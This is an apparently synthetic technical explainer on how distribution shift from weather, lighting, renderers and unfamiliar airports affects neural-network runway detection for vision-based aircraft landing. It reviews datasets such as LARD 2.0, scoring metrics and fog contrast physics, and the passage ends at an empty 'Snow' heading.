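# Distribution shift in learned runway detection: how weather, lighting and sensor degradation affect vision-based landing

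## How a learned landing system finds the runway, and what distribution shift means

Vision-based landing uses a camera on an aircraft to work out where the aircraft is relative to the runway. Experimental systems do this with neural networks, which are programs that engineers fit to many labelled images instead of writing the rules by hand. The engineers then measure the network's accuracy on a limited set of other images. Fog, low sun, darkness, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar airport can produce images unlike any in that set, and accuracy can fall. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those its developers trained and tested it on.

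### Why aircraft makers want a camera

Automatic landing is a mature technology, but crews use it sparingly. Most automatic landings follow the instrument landing system (ILS), a set of ground transmitters whose radio beams mark the path to the runway. Aircraft and vehicles on the airport surface can disturb those beams. Air traffic controllers may therefore have to keep protected areas clear during automatic landings, which reduces the number of flights the runway can handle, according to *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma et al., 2026), a study largely from Airbus. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere et al., 2025) adds that the equipment is expensive to install and maintain, and that airports accept the loss of capacity only in bad weather.

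A newer alternative to ILS uses a station at the airport to correct positions calculated from satellite signals. It removes some of the limits of ILS, but an attacker can jam or counterfeit the satellite signals, and disturbances in the upper atmosphere make the system harder to certify for the lowest visibility. A camera needs neither ground transmitters nor satellites, so Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, treat vision as a backup for when GPS or ILS is degraded, jammed or unavailable. Ducoffe and colleagues are also motivated by the longer-term prospect of airliners with one pilot, who may not manage every task of a landing alone.

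Airlines rely on automatic landing most in poor visibility, when an ordinary camera is least useful. The Airbus design therefore uses a filter to combine the camera's position estimate with satellite, ILS, inertial and radio-altimeter measurements, weighting each by its estimated uncertainty. If the camera's estimate is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is small, the combined position would be pulled away from the true one.

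### From image to position

The usual design has three stages. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) takes it from the company Daedalean, and other groups follow the same outline.

A learned landing system first runs a runway detector, a network that takes the full image and outputs rectangular boxes, each with a confidence score. Many recent runway detectors belong to the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which produces all its boxes in a single pass, making it fast enough to use in flight. A detector can output thousands of boxes for one image, many of them overlapping. A clean-up step deletes boxes that overlap heavily with a higher-scoring one, and a threshold then removes those with low scores.

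Next the system crops the image around the remaining box and passes the crop to a second network, which locates the keypoints, usually the runway's four corners. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* that the crop must contain the whole runway, because the position estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. The crop must also be tight, because a loose one adds interpolation error to the corner positions.

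Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, show how a network can locate a runway corner at a finer resolution than its internal grid. For each corner, the network computes a coarse grid of scores, converts them into probabilities, and averages the grid positions, weighted by those probabilities. If column 10 has a probability of 0.7 and column 11 has 0.3, the estimate is column 10.3. This calculation returns a coordinate for any input, including a crop with no runway in it.

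The last stage involves no learning. A geometric solver takes the corner positions in the image and the surveyed coordinates of the same corners on the ground, and searches for the pose, meaning the position and orientation of the camera, that best reconciles them. Engineers call this the Perspective-n-Point (PnP) problem. With yᵢ for the image position of corner i, ξᵢ for its known place in the world, p for the camera's position and R for its orientation, the solver looks for the p and R that minimise

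Σᵢ ‖ yᵢ − project(ξᵢ; p, R) ‖²

where "project" computes the pixel at which a world point would appear from that pose. The pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. Each corner supplies two numbers, so three corners are the bare minimum and a fourth gives some redundancy. If the aircraft's inertial system supplies the orientation, only three unknowns remain, and two corners are enough, as Klushyn and colleagues note. Small errors in the corners can grow in this step.

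Some newer systems merge the first two stages. Theau and Ducoffe, like the Airbus group behind the filter design, use a single network that outputs the box and the corners together. Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026), in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, add five lines per runway to the output, because the near corners leave the frame late in the approach while the edges stay partly in view. Their training set has 6,730 real images from 95 airports. On average, 85% of a runway's corners and 94% of its lines are visible in these images. They measured accuracy only in the image, so the expected gain in position accuracy is still untested.

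### How small the runway is

The images in LARD 2.0, a public dataset for this task, are 1,024 pixels wide with a field of view of 60 degrees. Half the width divided by the tangent of half the angle gives the focal length in pixels:

f = 512 / tan 30° ≈ 887 pixels

An object of width w at distance d then covers about f × w / d pixels. At 6 km, where the dataset's approaches begin, a runway 45 m wide covers 887 × 45 / 6,000, or about 7 pixels.

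The runway's height in the image follows from the glide path. A 3-degree path that meets the runway about 300 m beyond its near end puts the aircraft about 330 m above the runway at this distance, so the near end appears 887 × 330 / 6,000 ≈ 49 pixels below the horizon. The far end of a 3 km runway is 9 km away and appears about 33 pixels below the horizon, so the whole runway is about 16 pixels tall.

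A box of 7 by 16 pixels takes up roughly one ten-thousandth of the image. A water droplet that blurs a patch only ten pixels across can hide the full width of a runway this small. At 280 m from the threshold, where the dataset's approach segment ends, the same runway is about 143 pixels wide, so one network has to detect runways at both sizes.

### Scoring a detector

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted box fits the true one. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Small position errors lower IoU more when the runway is distant. Moving the 7-by-16 box sideways by one pixel leaves a shared area of 96 pixels out of a combined 128, an IoU of 0.75. Moving it two pixels lowers the IoU to 0.56, whereas the same two-pixel error at 280 m leaves an IoU of 0.97.

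A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with a true runway reaches a chosen threshold, commonly 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of true runways that the detector found. Both depend on how many low-confidence boxes the engineers keep, so the usual practice is to rank the boxes by confidence and recompute the two figures after each one. Take an invented test set with four runways, on which a detector outputs five boxes:

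| Confidence | IoU with a true runway | Precision and recall so far, threshold 0.5 | Precision and recall so far, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 and 0.25 | 1.00 and 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0 (a taxiway) | 0.67 and 0.50 | 0.33 and 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 and 0.75 | 0.40 and 0.50 |

Average precision condenses such a column into one number. Zouzou and colleagues describe a version that takes the best precision at or above each of the recall levels 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 and averages the eleven values. At the 0.5 threshold the values are 1.00 six times, 0.75 twice and 0 three times, which gives 0.68. At the 0.7 threshold the same five boxes score 0.41. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over all classes of object. Runway detection has only one class, so the two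 are equal. mAP50 is the score at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and mAP alone often means the average over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

The choice of threshold matters just as much on real benchmarks. One detector from Bougacha and colleagues scored 0.967 on mAP50 but 0.697 on the averaged mAP on the same images. It finds nearly every runway but often places the box loosely. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at 0.7 for safety reasons. The paper's small YOLO model reached a precision of 0.869 and a recall of 0.781 on 2,212 synthetic images of runways absent from its training data. It missed a runway or drew a false box on about 20% of the images.

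A predicted box can have a high IoU and still cut off part of the runway that the next stage needs. If the box covers nine-tenths of the true box and nothing else, its IoU is 0.90, but it misses at least one end or side of the runway. A box that contains the entire runway plus a quarter more area keeps every corner, yet scores only 0.80. Zouzou and colleagues therefore also measure the shared area divided by the area of the true box, and call a detection robust only if that ratio equals 1 and the IoU is high enough.

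### What shifts

Every one of these scores is an average over a particular set of test images. Write x for an image and y for the correct answer, say the positions of the four corners. The images and answers from development follow a joint probability distribution, which splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) describes how often each kind of image occurs. P(y | x) describes which corner positions are correct, given the image. Distribution shift means that P(x, y) in service differs from P(x, y) in development, so the test score no longer predicts performance in service.

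In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. For example, haze over a familiar runway lowers the contrast and alters almost every pixel, but a person labelling the hazy image would mark the runway corners in the same places as in a clear image taken from the same spot. Changes in lighting and sensor are also covariate shifts. Ducoffe and colleagues built a test of one such shift into their dataset, in which a detector is trained on computer-rendered images and then run on footage of real landings at the same runways. Covariate shift can still cause harm even though the correct answer stays the same. As fog thickens, the image contains less and less information about where the corners are, until no method could recover them.

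Semantic shift is a change in the content of the scene. Snow may hide the markings, or the aircraft may approach a type of runway that the training data lacks. Such images had almost no chance of appearing in the development data, and the labelling rule may not cover them. For example, nobody may have decided where to put the corners of a runway whose edges lie under snow. In practice, semantic shift can be hard to separate from covariate shift, because a dusting of snow changes the brightness of the markings but hides them as it thickens.

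A third change is in how often each condition occurs, which is easier to overlook because every image looks familiar. If c is a condition such as day or dusk, the overall distribution is a weighted mixture, P(x) = Σ P(c) · P(x | c), and the weights P(c) can change while everything else stays fixed. A detector might find 95% of runways by day and 70% at dusk. If a tenth of the test images show dusk, its recall on the test set is 92.5%, but it falls to 82.5% for an airline that flies half its approaches at dusk. This is a covariate shift, but engineers who have kept separate scores for each condition can calculate the new average in advance. They can't do this for haze if the test set contains none, because they have no score for it.

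Klushyn and colleagues' dataset contains more than a million images from onboard cameras, taken by day, at dusk, at dawn and at night. On a real approach to Charlotte Douglas International Airport in fog, conditions that differed from the training data, their system failed in several frames, and its uncertainty estimates for the runway corners did not consistently increase when it failed. One approach can't establish a failure rate, but this one supports a warning from Valentin and colleagues that a network can be confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar input.

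### Three boundaries that do not coincide

Whether an image counts as "unfamiliar" depends on what one compares it with, and the literature uses three yardsticks.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which the learned component should work. The term comes from automated driving, and aviation regulators have adopted it. For runway detection, Dario and colleagues require a runway with standard markings that is fully visible in clear daylight, and an aircraft inside a defined approach cone for exactly one runway. Designers can change an ODD. The first version of LARD allowed a bank angle of at most 10 degrees at any distance, while LARD 2.0 allows up to 30 degrees beyond 4.5 km. The same image, taken at a 20-degree bank 5 km out, therefore falls outside the older definition but inside the newer one.

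An image is in-distribution if it resembles the model's training data, and out-of-distribution if it does not. The model scope is the set of inputs on which a particular trained model is accurate enough. It can exclude some in-distribution images and include some out-of-distribution ones. Two networks with identical training data can have different scopes.

Dario and colleagues place the training distribution and the model scope inside the operational design domain (ODD), because developers should collect data that match the ODD and should not give the model inputs from outside it. They acknowledge that this is not guaranteed, and their own data included exceptions. Of the 12,212 LARD training images they examined, only 7,868 (64%) lay inside the approach cone. They removed the other 36%, which fell outside the ODD, before training.

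The opposite mismatch, inside the ODD but outside the training distribution, is just as easy to produce. After that clean-up, 22 runways remained for training, and they can hardly resemble every runway the ODD admits. It admits any runway with the right markings in clear daylight, including those at desert airports, at island airports and in the middle of cities.

A model can also be accurate beyond its ODD. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector with only the runways inside their approach cone as targets, and it still found more than half of the 8,178 test runways just outside the cone. In Dario and colleagues' results, the detector made an error on about 22% of the uncorrupted test images from outside the approach cone, compared with about 20% of those from inside it.

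The most troublesome failures for a safety argument occur on images that lie inside the operational design domain and resemble the training data. Dario and colleagues ran two checks on each test image before it reached the detector. One compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach cone. The other compared four simple properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, with their range in the training data. The detector still erred on about one in five of the images that passed both checks, roughly its error rate on the whole test set. Four properties describe the training distribution only crudely, and a better check might have caught more of these errors. The result also applies only to ordinary images. When the team added strong artificial blur or noise, errors and rejections rose together.

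No one can draw the boundary of the model scope exactly, because that would require knowing the correct answer for every possible image. Unlike test images, images taken during an approach have no labels giving the correct answer. The landing system can check its operating conditions and compare the image with its training data, but it can only estimate whether the corners it computed are right.

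## What the training images contain and leave out

To train a runway detector, engineers need thousands of approach images with the runway labeled. Most published work uses computer-rendered images, because real ones are expensive to collect and hard to share.

Labels on real flight images can be unreliable. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) used private images from 27 airports in the United States. Software computed the labels from the GPS positions of the aircraft and the runway, so a badly calibrated camera could put the box in the wrong place, and a cloud could hide the runway inside it. Images from the same airport also tended to show the same runways from nearly the same points, so the set was less varied than its size suggests. Images of bad conditions are even harder to collect, because flying repeated approaches in them is dangerous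 and heavily regulated.

Companies that own recordings of real approaches rarely release them. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for precision approaches. The researchers wanted real images to compare with their rendered ones, but confidentiality limited them to the real images in LARD and frames from YouTube videos. For many of these frames, they did not know the camera's field of view or the aircraft's position.

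### From a scenario file to a labelled image

Engineers who use a renderer choose the camera's position, so they know it exactly. LARD 2.0 describes each scenario in a text file. The file's header gives the image size and the field of view. Each entry after that gives one pose (longitude, latitude, altitude and three angles), with the airport, the runway, a date and a time. The renderer draws the view from each pose in the file.

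A separate program computes the labels from the geometry. It takes the known position ξ of a runway corner, expresses it relative to the camera, and scales it by the focal length f:

(X, Y, Z) = R(ξ − p)

u = u₀ + f · X / Z,  v = v₀ + f · Y / Z

As in the pose solver, p is the camera's position and R is its orientation. Z is the distance along the viewing direction, and (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image. The pose is known here, so the result is the pixel (u, v) where the corner appears. Once somebody has measured the four corners of a runway, the program can label any number of images of it.

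Errors in the corner coordinates carry over into every one of those labels. Bougacha and colleagues started from an open database whose runway corners are usually a few metres off. With LARD 2.0's focal length of 887 pixels, a 3 m sideways error in a corner moves the label by 0.4 pixels at 6 km and 9.5 pixels at 280 m. Each renderer also stretches its imagery over its own terrain model and draws the same runway in a slightly different place, so even a perfect survey of the real runway would not help.

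The team therefore measured the corners separately in each renderer. They placed a virtual camera above the start of every runway, pointing straight down, and threw out views in which the runway or its markings were missing. In a 2025 presentation, Bougacha and colleagues counted about 12,000 overhead views, of which 8,000 passed this check. The team then trained a detector on 500 hand-labelled views to find the "piano", the block of white stripes at the start of a runway. They took the lower corners of this block as the runway's corners and used the camera's known position to convert those pixels into latitude and longitude. The training labels therefore depend on a second learned detector, and if it misplaces a runway's corners, the labels will be wrong in every image of that runway from the same renderer.

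### The two versions of LARD

The first version of LARD, from 2023, used only one renderer, Google Earth Studio, which builds its scenes from satellite photographs. The training set contains 14,433 images of 32 runways at 16 airports, about 450 per runway, and the synthetic test set contains 2,221 images from 40 airports. Ducoffe and colleagues also labelled 103 frames from landing videos by hand. The public collection has since grown to about 1,800 real images, by Chigot and colleagues' count.

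Version 1 covered only single-runway airports, but airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues. For version 2, they took the world's 300 busiest airports and dropped those with poor satellite imagery, which left 260 airports with close to 980 runways.

The approach cone, which limits where the aircraft may be, runs from 6,000 m to 280 m before the threshold, the line that marks the start of the landing surface. The aircraft may be up to 3 degrees to either side of the centreline, and its path may descend at 1.8 to 5.2 degrees towards a point 305 m beyond the threshold. At 6 km, the aircraft may therefore be up to about 314 m to either side of the centreline and roughly 200 to 570 m above the runway. The bank limit is 30 degrees at the far end, 15 degrees within 4.5 km and 10 degrees within 2.5 km.

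For each runway, the generator draws ten random poses in each of these three distance bands, with every permitted value equally likely. Airliners mostly fly close to the middle of the cone, so the dataset has many more views from the cone's edges than an airline's cameras would record. These views are useful for training, but they make the average test score a poor measure of performance on a typical landing. The scenario file also accepts recorded flight paths, so a user could draw the poses from real traffic instead.

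Five sources then render the same poses:

| Source | How it builds the scene | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Google Earth Studio | Satellite photographs with 3D buildings and some vegetation | 22,762 |
| ArcGIS | Satellite photographs laid over terrain | 21,863 |
| Bing Maps | Satellite photographs laid over terrain | 18,125 |
| X-Plane | Flight simulator with 3D runway models | 25,550 |
| Microsoft Flight Simulator | Flight simulator | 26,959 |

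These counts come from the 2025 presentation and add up to 115,259, while the later paper gives a total of about 110,000. Thirty poses for each of 980 runways in each of five sources would have produced 147,000 images. The team discarded images in which the camera was inside a hillside, the markings were missing, or the runway surface was rippled. They assigned about half of the airports to training and the rest to testing, so no test runway appears in the training set.

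Version 2 contains only images in clear conditions because Bougacha and colleagues wanted comparable images from all five sources. The satellite-based sources cannot render clouds or changing weather and offer little support for night. The two flight simulators can render weather and darkness, and the team plans to include both in later subsets.

The selection also leaves out runways that a pilot could meet on a clear day, including those at less busy airports and those without piano-key threshold markings. The team also removed runways whose markings looked badly degraded. Most of these faults probably lay in the imagery, but some of the paint may really have been worn. The images stop 280 m before the threshold and rarely cut off part of the runway, so Fritsch and colleagues, who needed partly visible runways, decided against using LARD. Their own real test images extend from 6 km before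 the threshold to 1 km past it, and 22% of them show fewer than three runway corners. Zhu and colleagues note that LARD contains only single images, without the continuous sequences and inertial measurements that a navigation filter needs.

### Runways just outside the approach cone

At an airport with several runways, the labelling rule determines which of them the detector should find. If an aircraft is lined up with one of two parallel runways 200 m apart, with their thresholds side by side, the other runway stays within the 3-degree limit until the aircraft is 3.8 km away (200 / tan 3°). After that, the other runway no longer counts as a target, although it looks larger as the aircraft approaches.

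*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of the dataset comes from airports with parallel runways. Many images show two or three runways, and the second stage of the system cannot determine from the picture which one the crew intends to use. The team therefore painted a small coloured square into the corner of each such image, using red for the left runway, blue for the right and green for the centre. In flight, the system would have to get this information from the crew.

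Bougacha and colleagues tested how strictly the training targets should follow the cone. They defined an extended band for runways that exceed at least one limit but stay within twice the permitted range. They trained one detector to find only runways inside the operational design domain (ODD) and another, with the same settings, to find those in the extended band as well. The test images contain 53,610 runways inside the ODD and 8,178 in the band.

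| Training targets | mAP, inside the ODD only | mAP, inside and band | Extended mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD only | 0.697 | 0.650 | 0.688 |
| Inside and band | 0.627 | 0.694 | 0.698 |

The detector with the wider training scores clearly worse in the first column, but much of that gap comes from the scoring rule. The rule counts a box around a runway in the band as a false detection, even if the box fits perfectly. The extended mAP removes this penalty by counting whichever runways in the band give the detector its best score. The two detectors then differ by only 0.01, too little to rank two single models.

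The difference is much larger in the band itself, where the first detector found only 57% of the runways and the second found 95%. The second detector would be far less likely to lose the runway if an aircraft drifted slightly out of the cone. This remedy took little effort because a renderer can draw any pose. Engineers can't extend the training data this way to conditions that their renderer doesn't reproduce.

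### Training on one renderer and testing on another

In their second experiment, Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven YOLO detectors with identical settings. They trained five on a single source, five on all sources but one, and one on all five sources. They then tested every detector on images from each source, using only airports absent from the training set.

The detector trained on all five sources had the best average mAP50. Among the five single-source detectors, the one trained on Google Earth Studio scored highest and the one trained on X-Plane scored clearly lowest. The X-Plane detector did well on X-Plane images and poorly on images from every other source. Detectors trained on ArcGIS and Bing Maps did reasonably well on each other's images but less well on images from Google Earth Studio and Flight Simulator.

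Bougacha and colleagues suspect that the detector overfitted to the look of X-Plane's runways, which the simulator draws from 3D models with their own textures. If the same few surfaces recur at many airports, a detector can learn to recognise them instead of the shape and markings of a runway. Satellite photographs differ from one airport to the next, because each shows the actual surface with its own stains and repairs. Google Earth Studio adds 3D buildings to the photographs, so its images share features with both the flat maps and the simulators. The explanation fits the results, but the team did not test it, for example by replacing X-Plane's runway textures with satellite ones.

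Valentin and colleagues tested whether a network had picked up a renderer's style. They trained it to locate runway corners in images from four of the five sources, then split its internal signals into 512 recurring patterns and counted how often each appeared in images from each source. The half of the patterns that appeared most evenly across sources, including those for runway edges and threshold stripes, carried 82% of the weight in the network's final calculation. The other half, which followed the look of particular sources, carried 18%, so the network still relied partly on features of the rendering. A similar network with a larger error at new airports had almost the same split (80% to 20%), which means this measure does not yet predict how well a network transfers.

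In the eleven-detector experiment, the detector trained on all sources had roughly five times as many training images as a single-source one, and the paper describes no step to equalise the numbers. Some of that detector's advantage may therefore come from the number of images rather than their diversity. It was also trained on images from every renderer in the test set, so its score does not measure transfer to a new renderer.

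The detectors trained on four sources were tested on the source left out of their training. They scored between the single-source detectors and the detector trained on all sources, and closer to the latter, which suggests that variety helps with an unseen renderer. The test is uneven, however, because a detector trained without Bing Maps images has still been trained on ArcGIS images, which look much the same.

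Two other public datasets vary the weather but take most of their images from one renderer. *BARS* (2022) contains 10,256 images with pixel-level masks of the runway and its markings. The Runway Landing Dataset (2024) also uses masks.

| | BARS | Runway Landing Dataset | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of images | X-Plane 11 | Mainly X-Plane | Five renderers |
| Labels | Masks for the runway, threshold markings and aiming markings | Runway masks | Runway corners and boxes, with a flag for the ODD |
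| Part of the landing | From 500 m altitude to the runway | Full landing sequences | From 6 km to 280 m before the threshold |
| Weather | Varied | Varied | Clear |

Both therefore depend on the simulator whose images transferred worst in Bougacha and colleagues' comparison. Researchers who want varied weather and varied rendering in one public dataset have to generate the images themselves, for example with LARD 2.0's tools.

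### New airports

A detector can also fail at an airport missing from its training images, even if the renderer and weather match those in training. Runways differ in length, width, surface and markings. A network may also learn to rely on a coastline or motorway that appears in every training image of an airport. Ducoffe and colleagues limited the number of images per runway in the first LARD because a model trained on thousands of similar views could memorise them. Version 2 has about 120 images per runway, compared with 450 in the first training set, and covers many more runways.

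Valentin and colleagues' corner network allows a rough estimate of the loss in accuracy. The median corner error, in a crop 224 pixels wide, was 1.3 pixels on the training images and 1.9 pixels on test images of other airports in the same clear weather and rendering styles. The mean error rose much more, from 1.6 to 4.4 pixels, so a minority of images must have produced very large errors. The team attributes these to runways that were heavily obscured or partly out of frame. The training images presumably include such cases too, but their mean error was low, perhaps because the network had memorised them.

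That network was trained on a large collection of general images before it was trained on runways. A second network, which started from random values, did almost as well on the training images, with a median error of 1.5 pixels, but on the test images its median error was 3.2 pixels and its mean error was 7.4. An engineer who checked only familiar airports would have judged the two networks nearly equal.

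These figures combine the effect of new airports with the effect of new images. A third set, with new images of the training airports, would separate the two. For real images, Fritsch et al. and Chigot et al. also keep their test airports out of the training data. Otherwise, near-identical frames from one landing could appear in both the training and test data and inflate the score.

### From rendered images to flight

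Rendered images differ from camera images in texture, noise, optics and atmosphere, and how much each difference matters depends on distance. At 280 m, one pixel of a LARD 2.0 image covers about 0.3 m across the runway, so a satellite photograph coarser than that looks blurred. At 6 km, a pixel covers almost 7 m, which hides the blur. Noise and haze matter most at long range, where the runway is only about 7 pixels wide and 6 km of air has reduced its contrast. Rendered images have no sensor noise unless engineers add it, and those from satellite-based sources don't show changing weather.

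The virtual lens is also nearly perfect. Zhu and colleagues calibrated their simulated cameras like physical ones and found distortion coefficients of around a thousandth or less. A real camera may look through a windscreen, and may be mounted in a different place from the simulated one. LARD's synthetic images show the view from a camera in the nose, but most of its real frames come from cockpits, and the runway tends to appear lower and further to the right in those frames.

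Chigot and colleagues measured how far rendered images can replace real ones. They trained the same type of detector on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports, on 10,000 images rendered in X-Plane 12 covering 199 airports, and on both sets together. They tested each detector on 200 real daytime images from eight other airports. Average precision was 0.586 with real images only, 0.590 with rendered images only, and 0.653 with both.

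Real and rendered training produced nearly the same score, but the rendered set had ten times as many images and airports, which may have made up for its lack of realism. The detector had also learned from ordinary photographs before either kind of training. The mixed result is more informative. Adding 1,000 real images to the 10,000 rendered ones raised the score by 0.063, so the real images evidently contained something that the rendered ones did not.

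At night the rendered images made a larger difference. The detector trained on real daytime images scored 0.152 on 200 real night images from the same eight airports. A detector trained only on rendered images, half of them night scenes, scored 0.432, and adding the real daytime images barely changed this (0.434). Adding a training term that pushes the network to represent real and rendered runways alike gave 0.438, but with 200 test images, such a small gain could be chance. All these scores are well below the daytime ones. Without a detector trained on real night images, nobody can tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the rendering and how much from the darkness.

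Training on more simulators may not close the gap to real images. Bougacha and colleagues claim only that a mixture of sources generalises better *across sources*, which their experiment supports. It includes no real images, and its ranking of sources may not hold for them. X-Plane was the worst single source for transfer to other renderers, yet in a separate study X-Plane 12 alone was enough to match a small real training set on real images. The two studies used different detectors and image sets, so these results don't conflict, but they show that a poor score on other renderers need not mean a poor score in flight. A detector can also score well across sources and then do poorly in flight, because all five sources share a clean virtual lens and noise-free pixels, and it can come to depend on those without losing points in the cross-source test.

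Researchers sometimes compare rendered and real images directly, without running a detector. A common method passes both sets through a general-purpose vision network and measures the distance between the two distributions of outputs. Zhu and colleagues warn that a small distance does not prove that the rendered set covers the variation in the real one. Their measure tests whether a simulated coastal, desert, mountain or urban approach resembles real images of the same category more than those of the others. The measure summarises each image as a whole, so a runway that fills one ten-thousandth of the picture can hardly affect the result. Zhu and colleagues state that their simulated data cannot replace validation on representative real flights.

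The only flight evidence for LARD 2.0 is one video from the 2025 presentation. Bougacha and colleagues ran a detector trained on all five sources over cockpit footage of a sunny landing at Lanzarote, an airport outside the dataset, and gave no score. A direct test would be to train detectors on the same total number of images from one, three and five renderers, then score them all on the same labelled flight images. The real frames already in LARD would be enough for a first attempt.

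## How fog, rain and snow change the image

Weather changes the light before it reaches the camera. Fog and rain lower the contrast of the runway, wet asphalt reflects the sky, and snow on the runway can cover the markings. LARD 2.0 and the tests by Dario and colleagues don't include bad weather, so engineers studying its effect on a learned landing system have to start from optics and a few experiments.

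### Why contrast falls with distance

Fog consists of water droplets about a hundredth of a millimetre across. In each metre of air they scatter a fixed fraction β of the light travelling from the runway to the camera, so after a distance d only the fraction exp(−βd) arrives. The same droplets also scatter daylight into the camera. The longer the path, the more of this extra light the camera receives, up to the brightness A of the fog at the horizon. In uniform, evenly lit fog, a surface of brightness L₀ appears with the brightness

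L = L₀ · exp(−βd) + A · (1 − exp(−βd))

Now take two neighbouring surfaces, such as white threshold paint and the asphalt beside it. The second term is the same for both, so it cancels when one brightness is subtracted from the other. Dividing the difference by A gives the contrast:

C = C₀ · exp(−βd)

where C₀ is the contrast in perfectly clear air. Meteorologists define the visibility V as the distance at which a black object seen against the horizon keeps 5% of its contrast. Setting exp(−βV) = 0.05 gives

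β = ln 20 / V ≈ 3 / V

For a runway 3 km long, seen from 3 km before its near end, the formula gives these values:

| Visibility | Contrast left at the near end (3 km) | Contrast left at the far end (6 km) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 41% | 17% |
| 5 km | 17% | 2.7% |
| 1.5 km | 0.25% | below 0.001% |

Many cameras store brightness in 256 steps. If paint and asphalt differ by 100 steps in clear air, they differ by 41 steps at 10 km visibility and by 17 at 5 km. At 1.5 km visibility, the difference is a quarter of a step, which is lost in rounding and sensor noise.

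The far corners of the runway always fade before the near ones. The ratio of far-end to near-end contrast is exp(−βℓ), where ℓ is the runway length, and it stays the same throughout the approach. At 5 km visibility, the far corners of a 3 km runway have about a sixth of the contrast of the near ones. The far end is also smaller in the image. From 3 km out, a 45 m runway in a LARD 2.0 image is 13 pixels wide at the near end and 7 at the far end.

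This makes the end of the approach difficult for a system that relies on corners. When an aircraft crosses the threshold in 1.5 km visibility, the near corners have left the frame, and the far corners, still 3 km ahead, keep 0.25% of their contrast. The nearby parts of the runway's edges are still visible, so the line outputs that Fritsch and colleagues added for reasons that apply in clear air might also help in fog.

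### Runway visual range and the approach categories

Airports report a different quantity to landing crews, the runway visual range (RVR), which is the distance over which a pilot on the centreline can see the runway's markings or the lights along its edges or centre. Instruments beside the runway measure how strongly the air weakens or scatters light, and a computer combines the result with the brightness of the lamps and of the background. Lamps can be visible from much further away than painted markings, particularly in the dark, so the RVR can be 550 m when the visibility V is well below 550 m.

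EASA, the European aviation regulator, classifies approaches by decision height, the height at which the crew must either see the required visual references or go around. Its *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022) sets the minimum decision height at 60 m (200 ft) for Category I, or 45 m with special authorisation, and at 30 m for Category II. Category III covers lower decision heights and landings with no decision height. International standards pair Category I with a runway visual range (RVR) of at least 550 m, and Category II with at least 300 m.

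By the contrast law, a camera would receive little contrast from the threshold markings at these limits. On a 3-degree path to a point 305 m beyond the threshold, an aircraft at a height of 60 m is about 840 m before the threshold. If V is 550 m, the markings keep 1% of their contrast at that distance. At the Category II limit, the aircraft is about 270 m from the threshold, and the markings keep 7% if V is 300 m. Both percentages are upper bounds, because V may be lower than the RVR.

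Pilots can continue in such weather because the approach lights extend up to 900 m from the threshold, so the nearest lamps are close to the aircraft. Those lamps are not targets for a network trained to find the four runway corners. In Category II weather, the corners would become visible at about 280 m, the distance where LARD 2.0's images stop.

The instruments also measure the air near the ground, but the camera's line of sight slopes down through air that may be less clear. Good visibility measured at the runway therefore doesn't guarantee a clear view from the approach path.

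Fog hardly weakens radio beams, so radio guidance avoids this problem. EASA lists variables that a manufacturer must consider when demonstrating an automatic landing, including wind, landing weight and radio signal characteristics. The list omits visibility, which would have to be among the most important variables for a camera-based system.

### Rain, wet runways and low cloud

Raindrops are much larger and fewer than fog droplets. In a LARD-like image, a 2 mm drop 5 m from the camera covers about a third of a pixel. Most drops therefore merge into a pale veil, which lowers contrast roughly as fog does. The few that pass close to the camera appear as streaks.

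An airliner approaches at about 70 m/s, whereas a drop of this size falls at about 7 m/s, so the drops seem to fly almost straight at the camera. Their streaks spread outwards from the point towards which the aircraft is moving, which lies close to the runway, and are shortest there. Artificial rain with parallel vertical streaks reproduces the view of someone standing still. (Drops that land on the lens do a different kind of damage, by blurring whole patches of the image.)

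Water on the runway also changes how its surface looks. A thin film darkens asphalt and can make the painted markings stand out more. Standing water makes them stand out less, because the camera views it at a shallow angle. A smooth water surface reflects about 2% of the light that strikes it from directly above, but about 70% of the light that strikes it at 3 degrees to the surface. A flooded patch therefore reflects the sky near the horizon, and less than a third of the light from the paint underneath leaves the water toward the camera. Wet asphalt may even look brighter than the grass beside it, whereas dry asphalt is darker than the grass in many training images.

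Low cloud changes the image more abruptly. If its base is 100 m above the runway, an aircraft on the same 3-degree path leaves the cloud about 1.6 km before the threshold. The runway is absent from the image until then, and appears about 25 pixels wide a moment later. A ragged cloud base can also hide one corner of the runway and leave the other three visible.

Cloud can also corrupt training, because automatic labels like those of Chigot and colleagues put a box around the runway even when cloud hides it. A detector trained on many such images could learn to predict a runway from the surrounding landscape, and it would then return a box with high confidence even when the runway isn't visible.

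### Snow

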